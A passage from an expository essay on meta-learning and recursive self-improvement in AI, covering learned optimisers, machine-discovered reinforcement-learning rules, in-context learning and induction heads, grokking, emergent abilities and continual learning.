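Most of these systems have two loops, one inside the other. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) calls them the *inner loop*, which learns a single task, and the *outer loop*, which adjusts how the inner loop learns based on its results on many tasks.

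Let φ stand for the weights that the inner loop changes and θ for the settings of the learning algorithm. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write each inner step as

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ; θ)

Here gₜ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and U is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of weights. After N steps the outer loop measures the remaining error, averaged over the tasks. If we write that average as L(θ), the outer step is

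θ ← θ − b × dL/dθ

where b is the outer loop's own step size. In plain gradient descent U is just a × gₜ, so θ is one number, the inner step size a.

Suppose that each task is to find a hidden number c, and that a guess of x has a loss of (x − c)²/2. The gradient is x − c, so an inner step with step size a moves the guess to x − a(x − c), which multiplies its distance from c by 1 − a. After three steps, the remaining error is (1 − a)³ of the original, which is 0.729 if a is 0.1 and 0.001 if a is 0.9. This fraction doesn't depend on c, so a learner with a good step size also learns new targets.

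The outer loop can find a good step size by itself. If the average squared distance at the start is 1, the average loss after three steps is (1 − a)⁶/2, and its gradient with respect to a is −3(1 − a)⁵. Starting with a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the first two outer steps raise a to about 0.28 and then 0.34. The error left after three inner steps falls from 0.729 to 0.378 and then to 0.292. It keeps falling by smaller amounts as a approaches 1, the value at which the learner would reach the target in one step. The capacity to learn rises smoothly through the same kind of training used to teach a network anything else.

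The example also shows how a learned learning rule can fail. The outer loop made the learner much better at the tasks it saw, but worse at a task three times as steep, with a loss of 3(x − c)²/2. Each inner step on this task multiplies the error by 1 − 3a. If a is 0.9, that factor is −1.7, so the learner overshoots every time and ends up almost five times as far from the target as it began. The slow learner with a = 0.1 has about a third of its error left.

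### Learned optimisers

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The standard one, Adam, is a hand-designed formula that scales each weight's steps using running averages of its recent gradients. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network.

VeLO, built at Google in 2022, was the largest attempt. Metz and colleagues spent about 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, to run the outer loop on a wide variety of tasks. They estimated how to improve θ by making small random changes to it, training models to completion with each version and comparing the results. On 83 test tasks resembling the training ones, VeLO without any tuning trained faster than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them.

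VeLO performed worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It lagged behind hand-designed optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and on a language model with 8 billion parameters it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser. It was trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps and became unreliable on longer ones. Its training included no reinforcement learning, and in one such test a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to walk learned only to stand in place. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, also disputed the main claims made for VeLO. On an independent benchmark, they found that it needed tuning for each problem and reduced the training loss no faster than its competitors.

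Since those results, learned optimisers have come to take far less compute to train and to generalise much better. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) ran their outer loop for 4.5 hours on a single GPU, using small networks that classified 8 by 8 pixel images. The resulting optimiser trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in the outer loop, and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, the common variant of Adam.

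They achieved this partly by leaving less for the network to learn. VeLO sets its own step sizes, whereas Celo2 leaves the overall step size to the user and rescales the network's output to a standard size before applying it. In the steep task above, rescaling would stop the steeper slope from producing a bigger step. Celo2 also borrows an operation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. The outer loop learned something general, but within a human-made design that ruled out many possible failures.

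Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained a learned optimiser for long runs. An outer loop that always restarts from scratch mostly trains the optimiser on the early part of a run, so they often restarted from the point in an earlier run where progress had stopped. They also trained the optimiser to imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually shifted from imitation to lowering the loss. Their best version beat AdamW on every task and beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still ahead at 1.3 billion. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was trained on runs of only 160 steps and still worked when training language models for 100,000 steps.

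Learned optimisers generalise vastly further than they did in 2022, but their lead over the best human-designed optimisers is still small. This looks like steady engineering progress, and it isn't evidence for or against the idea that an optimiser can learn to learn.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives rewards. A hand-designed algorithm typically has the agent predict its future reward and learn from its prediction errors. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) uses an outer loop to discover both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The rule was discovered using only toy environments, but agents that used it learned to play Atari games with some success.

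The same DeepMind group went much further with DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, every agent makes extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. A shared neural network, the *meta-network*, takes in an agent's outputs and rewards and determines how its actions and predictions should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its advice is useless.
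3. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after learning this way, and adjusts the meta-network so that future agents will do better.
4. When the process ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in new environments.

A version called Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games, then trained agents on two unfamiliar families of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Disco103 learned from all three families. Oh and colleagues tested both rules on games that neither had been trained on, including NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban, and report that across their benchmarks DiscoRL matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms. The rule also improved as they increased the number and variety of environments. The agents' extra predictions had acquired meanings of their own, such as indicating that a large reward was coming.

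Disco103 has done less well in later tests. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a standard algorithm from the 2010s, on six small tasks designed by people. Gaspard also ran a new outer loop from scratch, in which the agents learned to play sixteen games made from randomly generated neural networks. The table gives the average score of five agents after 4 million steps, and higher is better.

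| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's new rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games. The test put Disco103 at a disadvantage, because it had been learned using larger agents that took the screen as input and trained for up to 200 million steps, while Gaspard's agents were small networks that took the game's memory as input. Even so, a general rule would have done better. Gaspard's own rule lost to DQN on all six games but, after about 616 GPU-hours of training, beat the untrained rule on all six. A modest outer loop therefore produced a modest ability to teach, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a system either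 has that ability or lacks it.

DiscoRL also had trouble adapting to other learning agents. It had learned in environments with one agent, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested it alongside a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent was paired with the partner as it had been before training, the pair scored 0.12 lower than it had at the start. The agent itself had become slightly worse, which the team's improvement hid. DiscoRL did well in other conditions. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with a hand-designed method called MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while DiscoRL's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

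### Learning with frozen weights

In the inner loop, a recurrent network can learn without changing any weights, by changing the memory it carries from one step to the next. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out nine times in ten and the other once in ten, and the good machine is chosen afresh in every round. Ordinary training over many rounds will teach a recurrent network to try a machine and stay with it if it pays. Within each round, the trained network then learns which machine is good with its weights frozen.

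In practice the researcher only has to give the network the right information. In the game in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, an agent must uncover the red tiles on a board of 49 while avoiding the blue ones. At each move the network receives the board, its last action and the reward it got. The outer loop is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

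Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose group was surprised when this kind of learning appeared in its networks, said that "it's something that just happens". He said it requires only a system with a memory, reinforcement learning that shapes how the system uses the memory, and a series of related tasks. The remark appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, published shortly after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3.

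GPT-3 learned to learn without anyone designing it to. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection from the internet. Yet if its prompt contained a few scrambled words with their solutions and then a new scrambled word, it could often solve the new one. This is *in-context learning*, in which a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

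Training would reward this because it helps a model predict text. If a web page lists French words with their English translations, a model predicts the rest of the page better when it can tell from the first few lines what kind of list it is. The internet contains far too many such small patterns to memorise, so a general method for picking up a pattern helps on page after page. The model acquires this method in the outer loop, which is training, and uses it in the inner loop, as it reads each page.

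In simple cases we can say which algorithm the inner loop resembles. Suppose the input contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then asks which number goes with 3. One way to answer is to assume that y = w × x, start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2 and the prediction is 6.

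A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, can get the same answer without computing w. Its main operation, *attention*, combines information from earlier parts of the input. In the simplest form, linear attention, the network multiplies a query by each earlier item's key, multiplies each result by that item's value, and adds up the products. If the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the query is 3, the sum is 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. The two methods agree for any list of pairs because they do the same multiplications in a different order.

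This shows that a transformer could learn by gradient descent as it reads, and some evidence suggests that small ones do something similar. In 2022 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on problems of this kind and found that the models' predictions closely matched those of standard methods such as gradient descent and least squares. Irie, Schlag and colleagues note in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) that, more generally, transformers with linear attention are mathematically equivalent to a pair of networks in which one keeps rewriting the other's weights as the input arrives. Large language models use a more complicated form of attention and learn from text, so these results don't establish what GPT-3 was doing when it unscrambled words.

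### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and a similar design. Branwen argued that GPT-2 had probably been too small, or trained too briefly, to find general methods of learning. A small network does best by memorising or by relying on superficial patterns. With enough data, those shortcuts stop working well, and the simplest way to predict many sums is to learn arithmetic. By the same reasoning, the simplest way to predict many different tasks is to learn how to learn them. That ability could still appear either smoothly or abruptly.

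The *scaling hypothesis* generalises from cases like this. It holds that larger networks, with more computing power and more varied data, become better learners as well as more knowledgeable. In its strong form, it holds that simple networks and learning algorithms would reach AGI at sufficient scale. The hypothesis is nearly the opposite of a Kwisatz Haderach argument, because it implies that networks learn how to learn as they scale up, without anyone having to discover that ability.

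GPT-3 is good evidence for the weaker claim. People had expected learning to learn to need special designs, but GPT-3 acquired it by training on next-word prediction. The strong form is harder to assess. GPT-3 shows that scale can produce one important ability that nobody built in, but that doesn't mean scale will produce all the others. Progress since then doesn't settle the question either, because companies changed their training methods while they scaled up, for example by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning.

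### Who improves the outer loop?

Someone who holds the single-step view can accept all of these results and reply that people still design the outer loop. In the hidden-number example, training improved a, but a person chose b, the loss and the tasks. DeepMind's researchers designed the process that produced DiscoRL. Huang and colleagues used AdamW to train the optimiser that beats it. GPT-3 gets better at a task while reading about it, but this doesn't change the training procedure OpenAI designed. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of outer loop, including evolution and language models that propose code, but people still had to choose among them. On this view, the systems are like the student of Spanish just after she switched to self-testing, because they learn better but don't improve the process that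 improved their learning.

An obvious way to make learned optimisers recursive is to use them in the outer loop as well. Metz and colleagues tried this in 2020. Their optimiser trained new learned optimisers from scratch about as well as Adam did for 10,000 steps, after which the results got worse.

*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman et al., 2021) then removed the hand-designed optimiser altogether. It started with ten learned optimisers whose weights were random and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of the ten on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimiser that had been training it. At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged. After some days a few became competent, and these trained the others faster. By the end of the ten-day run, on half a million processor cores,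 they beat an Adam tuned separately for each task.

This was recursive self-improvement, and it sped up, which the Darwin Gödel Machine never clearly did. But the acceleration began from almost nothing, where there is a lot of room to improve, and the comparison with Adam used the same kinds of task as the training. Ten days is also too short to show whether progress would have levelled off.

Schmidhuber's more radical answer was to put all the levels into one system. In the abstract of his 1987 diploma thesis, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, he argues that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. Partly influenced by EURISKO, he also proposed applying the strategies to themselves. In slides from a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) listed the thesis as "First concrete RSI" (recursive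 self-improvement). He was more modest in the abstract, where he concedes that the experiments did not show concrete cases of self-reference and that the available computers were far too weak.

*A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) proposes a network in which every connection has an address. Some of the network's outputs select a weight to read, and others select a weight to change and set the size of the change. With a million connections, an address takes only 20 outputs. The weights that control this reading and changing have addresses too, so the network can change how it changes itself, and so on, in principle without limit. Schmidhuber offered the design only as a proof of possibility and ran no experiments. Training it would have been slow, because the work per time step grows with the square of the number of connections, or a little faster.

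Irie and colleagues, who included Schmidhuber, built a practical version in 2022. A single matrix of weights, W, produces the network's output and also the instructions for changing W:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + s × (v − v̄) ⊗ k

The key k selects the association to change. W currently returns v̄ for that key, v is the new value, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move from v̄ towards v. The symbol ⊗ combines the two lists of numbers into a matrix of changes. W generates all of these quantities.

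They tested it on a stream of images in which the network had to name each image before it saw the correct label. The stream began with handwritten characters, then switched without warning to photographs from five new classes. On the first photograph of each class, the network was right 20.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. By the tenth, it was right 58.0 percent of the time, having learned the new classes only through its own changes to W. A similar network that could not change the way it learned reached 54.8 percent.

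The extra level of self-reference therefore raised accuracy by about three points on the tenth photograph. It didn't help on simpler tests with no switch between tasks. The two networks tied at 47.0 percent with one example of each class, and the self-referential one was slightly behind, 61.4 to 62.7 percent, with five. Networks that can change how they change themselves exist, but so far the benefit is small.

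The objection still partly applies even to this design, because gradient descent sets W's starting values. Schmidhuber conceded in 1993 that there is "no way of making everything adaptive". Something has to favour the changes that lead to good results, and if the system could rewrite that too, nothing would steer it towards improvement. Metz and colleagues' ten optimisers trained one another, but a fixed procedure selected which ones to keep.

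But if a fixed outer rule disqualifies a system, it disqualifies people too, because nobody can choose the rule by which their synapses change. Schmidhuber remarked that he could not set the value of each of his synapses and could affect them only indirectly.

Learned optimisers give a fairly direct answer to the more useful question of how much a system can improve itself before it breaks down. In 2022 Metz and colleagues used VeLO, a learned optimiser, to train a copy of its own design from scratch on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell for about 500 steps and then rose sharply. VeLO kept making progress when it trained an older, simpler type of learned optimiser. They concluded that self-improving optimisers were out of reach for the time being, because training a system like VeLO was too unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from.

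## When gradual training produces sudden abilities

GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt came from ordinary training, which seems to favour the gradual view, but abilities that nobody designed can still appear suddenly. A network that changes only slightly at each training step sometimes stays poor at a task for a long time and then quickly becomes good at it. If the ability to learn can appear this way, the missing ingredient might exist after all, and a machine might gain it partway through an ordinary training run. Whether a sudden improvement is evidence for such an ingredient depends on what caused it.

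### Induction heads

In-context learning seems to arrive in a jump. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers at many points during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a text than the 50th. A model that learned nothing from what it was reading would predict both about equally well.

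In models with more than one layer, the gap stayed below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the model's size. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. For large models, this rise came only about 1 or 2 percent of the way through training.

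A small circuit formed in the same window. It joins two attention *heads* in different layers of the transformer. Each layer has several heads, which run the attention operation in parallel.

1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", the token for "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. When the model next reads "Mrs", the later head searches for tokens with that record, finds "Dursley" and makes it a more likely prediction.

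Olsson and colleagues call the later head an *induction head*, because it predicts that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random text. But on the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had the circuit, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The circuit needs two heads in sequence, and the one-layer models never showed the sudden improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer could form the whole circuit, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational and came from about 15 points in each training run.

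So this jump was a real change inside the model, and it resembles von Neumann's factory and copying machine, where neither part achieves much until something connects them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explained why the change is abrupt. They reduced a transformer to a few adjustable numbers and found that two of them accounted for nearly all of the effect. δ sets how strongly the earlier head attends to the previous token, and β sets how strongly the later head looks for matches. Both grow at a steady rate while the model's error hardly moves, because most of the benefit comes from having the two together. A tenth of the way through this period, each number is at a tenth of its final value, so their product is at only a hundredth. Once both are large enough, the error drops sharply.

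The timing is also fairly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation predicts when induction heads form, using only the length of the texts and the number of texts per training step. The size of the model makes no difference. Theorists don't yet agree on how the timing depends on text length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a waiting time that grows with the square of the length, while in Gibson and colleagues' theory it grows more slowly than the length. The two theories are based on different simplified transformers.

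Induction heads also turned out to be less important than they first seemed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave 12 language models ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed performance about as little as removing random heads, as long as the models kept their *function-vector heads*, which build a compact representation of the task. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm. Many of them had been induction heads earlier in training, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction mechanism makes the more effective function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

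Induction heads are therefore close to a discrete ingredient of learning, but they are a poor candidate for a Kwisatz Haderach. Any ordinary two-layer transformer can acquire them early in training, and larger models later develop something better.

### How many tasks before a model learns the method

Another apparent threshold depends on the variety of the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a large set of small prediction tasks. Each task had eight hidden numbers that determined how inputs became outputs, and the model had to work out this relationship from up to 16 examples.

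A model can do this by memorising the hidden numbers for every training task and then working out which task the examples fit. Or it can estimate the numbers from the examples with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works on tasks the model has never seen. Memorising gives a lower error on the training tasks, so you might expect every model to end up memorising if it trained for long enough.

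With few tasks, the models memorised. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they learned the general method instead, even though this left their training error higher than it could have been. More training data from the same tasks pushed models below the threshold further towards memorising, and models above it further towards the general method. For any fixed amount of data, performance changed smoothly with the number of tasks. The change got sharper as the data increased, and would become a true jump only with unlimited data.

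The threshold also moved when Raventós and colleagues changed the network or its training. For a smaller network it fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and *weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small, lowered it further. Gibson and colleagues showed why the threshold can move. Each of their tasks was a random rule for which of ten symbols tends to follow which, and their threshold was about 94 tasks. Near that number, they trained 64 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned the general method early, while others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

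They explained this as a race between a memorising circuit and a general one. The network relies more on whichever circuit predicts better early on, so that circuit gets more of the training and the other falls behind. They tested this by slowing down the general circuit without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead helped the memorising circuit by giving it information that identified the task, the threshold rose tenfold. The threshold of 94 therefore depended largely on which circuit learned faster.

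The general method can also disappear. When Gibson and colleagues used more than 94 tasks but fewer than about 7,000, the networks found the general method and then, with more training, went back to memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which a model memorises only after enough training to justify the added complexity. The paper also found that the time before a model goes back to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues had trained some small models for four times as long without moving the threshold, but a model could need much longer than that to go back to memorising.

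### Grokking

A model can learn its training examples long before it can solve new problems of the same kind. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which is the same as 1. The transformer got almost all of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but it did hardly better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it was almost perfect on those too. The researchers named this late generalisation *grokking*.

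Judging by the step counts, grokking is less sudden than its reputation suggests. The score on unseen problems took most of the run to rise from almost zero to almost perfect, and the rise looks abrupt only on a chart that counts steps in powers of ten. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined the inner workings of networks that had learned to add on such a clock. The networks turned each number into an angle and added by rotating around a circle. The circuit for this grew gradually while the score on unseen problems was still poor. The score rose sharply at the end, when training removed what the network had memorised.

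*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, reports that a race between circuits explains grokking too. The memorising circuit forms first, but the general one gets the same results with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used this idea to predict which networks would grok. They measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and how long they took to learn a general method for division. Memorising took about 37 passes through the data when the data filled 10 percent of the network's capacity, and about 1,000 when it filled 40 percent. Small networks therefore learned the general method before they could memorise, and showed no delay. Larger ones memorised first and then grokked.

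The two times crossed at a size close to the one where grokking began, though consistently a little off. Song and Ye's formulas also implied that on clocks with more than about 168 hours, no size of network would grok every time. They tried clocks with 197 and 199 hours, and none of the sizes they sampled grokked every time.

Language models mostly see each text once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, so they can't memorise a fixed set of problems and then keep practising it. A milder version of the delay does occur. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 percent accuracy sooner on phrases that had appeared word for word in their training text than on new ones. The researchers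 chose patterns with a measurable delay and left out a sixth pattern that showed none, so their result doesn't establish how common such delays are.

### Emergent abilities and the fifty-step task

Induction heads and grokking involve jumps during the training of one model, while the dispute over emergent abilities is about jumps between small and large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

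Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model succeeds only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 50 | Chance of getting all 50 right |
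|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

As training continues, the model gets slightly more steps right, but it goes from almost never finishing a task to usually finishing it. A small test exaggerates the jump, since a model with a 0.5 percent success rate has about a 60 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. The models seemed to learn four-digit addition suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but they improved smoothly when the score was the number of wrong characters. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities.

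This explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked scores on two sets of multiple-choice exams. Scores jumped when the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level. The jump remained when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, rather than whether its answer was right or wrong.

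Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that both sides were partly right. They trained hundreds of copies of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Copies of the same size split into those that could do it and those that could not, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. But the share of successful copies rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they see a jump wherever they first happen to get a successful one. However, successful copies did appear abruptly once the network had three layers, well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

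Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence also requires that nobody could have predicted the ability, but such abilities have become easier to predict. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models varying amounts of help with school mathematics problems, for example by blending in the predictions of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Small models that scored near zero on their own got some answers right with help, and their scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the researchers predicted the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while a standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low.

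### Forecasting a jump in the ability to learn

If a future model suddenly seemed much better at improving its own learning, the scoring might be responsible. A test might measure only whether the model had found a training method better than the best human one, so a model that had been getting closer for years would go straight from fail to pass. A forecaster could avoid the surprise by recording how close each attempt came. The method of van Adrichem and colleagues might also help. Researchers could reveal part of a known improvement and measure how much of it a model needs to find the rest. This would not work for improvements that nobody has discovered yet, because researchers would have no hints to give.

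Or the model might have formed a new circuit, as with induction heads. Past scores would then give little warning, and researchers would need to look inside the model. There may be early signs, since β and δ grew steadily before the jump and the circuit for clock arithmetic grew before the test score did. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually learn what to measure by taking apart the finished circuit, then go back to earlier stages of training. Nobody knows what to look for when no network has yet formed the circuit.

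The single-step view needs jumps of this kind, but they seem to be common, and most have small effects. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated a model's overall error into its error on different groups of examples and found frequent sudden improvements that the smooth total had hidden. If a model's ability to learn comes from many circuits that each appear suddenly at different times, that ability will rise fairly smoothly overall. A Kwisatz Haderach would need one circuit that matters far more than all the others. Induction heads are the most conspicuous circuit of this kind so far, since Olsson and colleagues could see their arrival as a bump in the overall training curve, but they turned out to be an intermediate stage on the way to something better.

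Finally, a smooth change can have sudden practical effects. In the fifty-step task, 45 correct steps are useless to someone who needs the whole task done. Suppose a laboratory asks a model to run 50-step experiments on training methods, and someone must check every attempt. At a success rate of 0.90 per step, the laboratory has to check about 194 attempts for each success, so it would do better to leave the work to people. At 0.95 it has to check 13, and at 0.99 fewer than two. The laboratory might start relying on the model within one or two model generations, even though the model has gained no new ingredient.

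Forecasting this kind of jump means extrapolating the reliability of single steps and working out how reliable they must be for the whole task to be worth delegating. Measurements of how long a task AI can complete take a similar approach. The calculation is harder in practice because mistakes are not independent and a model may correct its own. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right and fixes half its errors is in effect 95 percent reliable, and would finish the fifty-step task about 15 times as often as it would without the corrections.

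## Learning after deployment: is continual learning the missing ingredient?

Language models do nearly all their learning before anyone uses them. A company trains a model and freezes its weights, and every later conversation starts from those weights. If you teach the model how your office files its invoices, it can follow your instructions until the conversation ends, but the next conversation starts without them. People, by contrast, keep most of what they learn at work. Many who believe that AI lacks one essential thing now think it is *continual learning*, the ability to learn from experience after release and retain what was learned.

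Continual learning is a better candidate for a Kwisatz Haderach than the ability to rewrite code, because it concerns the learning algorithm itself. But its best-known advocates mean different things by it, and some expect it to arrive gradually.

### One algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes suspects that intelligence has a simple core. His 2025 argument for this has four steps and is based on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

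1. The cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which start out with random settings and can learn to see, speak or plan.
2. The algorithm can't be too complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome.
3. One brain design, without modification, produced farming, computers and rockets, although natural selection had prepared nobody for them.
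4. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. If any of them were complete, a simulation based on it could do whatever a cortex does, and the existing simulations are toys.

Byrnes concludes that at least one undiscovered learning algorithm leads to general intelligence and is very different from a language model's. He gives the example of a remote-controlled robot, which a person can learn to operate within a few hours without anyone running a research project first. Companies that want a language model to do something new tend to collect data on the task or build an environment for the model to practise in. He thinks an AI with the right algorithm would learn the job without this preparation.

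He expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks the algorithm would need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that language models took in 2022. The world already has far more computing power than that, so whoever found the algorithm could go from a working prototype to superintelligence with little further research.

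The genome argument is weaker than it sounds. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, while a programmer can write a transformer's training procedure in a few pages. Even if only a small part of the genome describes the brain, that part could still encode an algorithm with thousands of special parts, which people might have to discover one at a time. They would also probably build weak, inefficient versions first, which would give some warning.

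Byrnes's critics also ask why nobody has found the algorithm already, given how much money it would make. He replied that a famous problem can stay unsolved for a long time without having a complicated solution, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved it. This supports Byrnes's point that an old problem can be solved suddenly. But he had also predicted that language models would help researchers find the new algorithm only as search engines and software libraries do, and a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may contribute much more. If language models discovered the algorithm, it would be the next stage of a gradual process, although its effects could still be sudden.

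Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated a stronger claim, that further training cannot turn a network that learned by imitating text into a continual learner, so it would have to learn continually from the start. One reader suspected that the obstacle was mainly practical and economic, and that companies would work harder on continual learning if their current methods stopped producing results. The weight-updating experiments described below are some evidence for this reader's view, because they began with ordinary language models.

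### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from text, which shows a model what people said but not what would have happened if the model had acted. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model in use doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens, whereas an animal learns from such surprises all its life. He also thought the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn the particulars wherever it ends up.

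*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton, proposes agents that learn from one long stream of experience rather than from separate conversations. A health agent might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and judge its own advice by measurements such as resting heart rate. Language models have moved some way towards this, since companies now use reinforcement learning to train them on tasks where they act and see the results, but most of that experience still comes before release.

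Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does very well after 100 hours and has the better career. He thought models were like the first student, but even more so.

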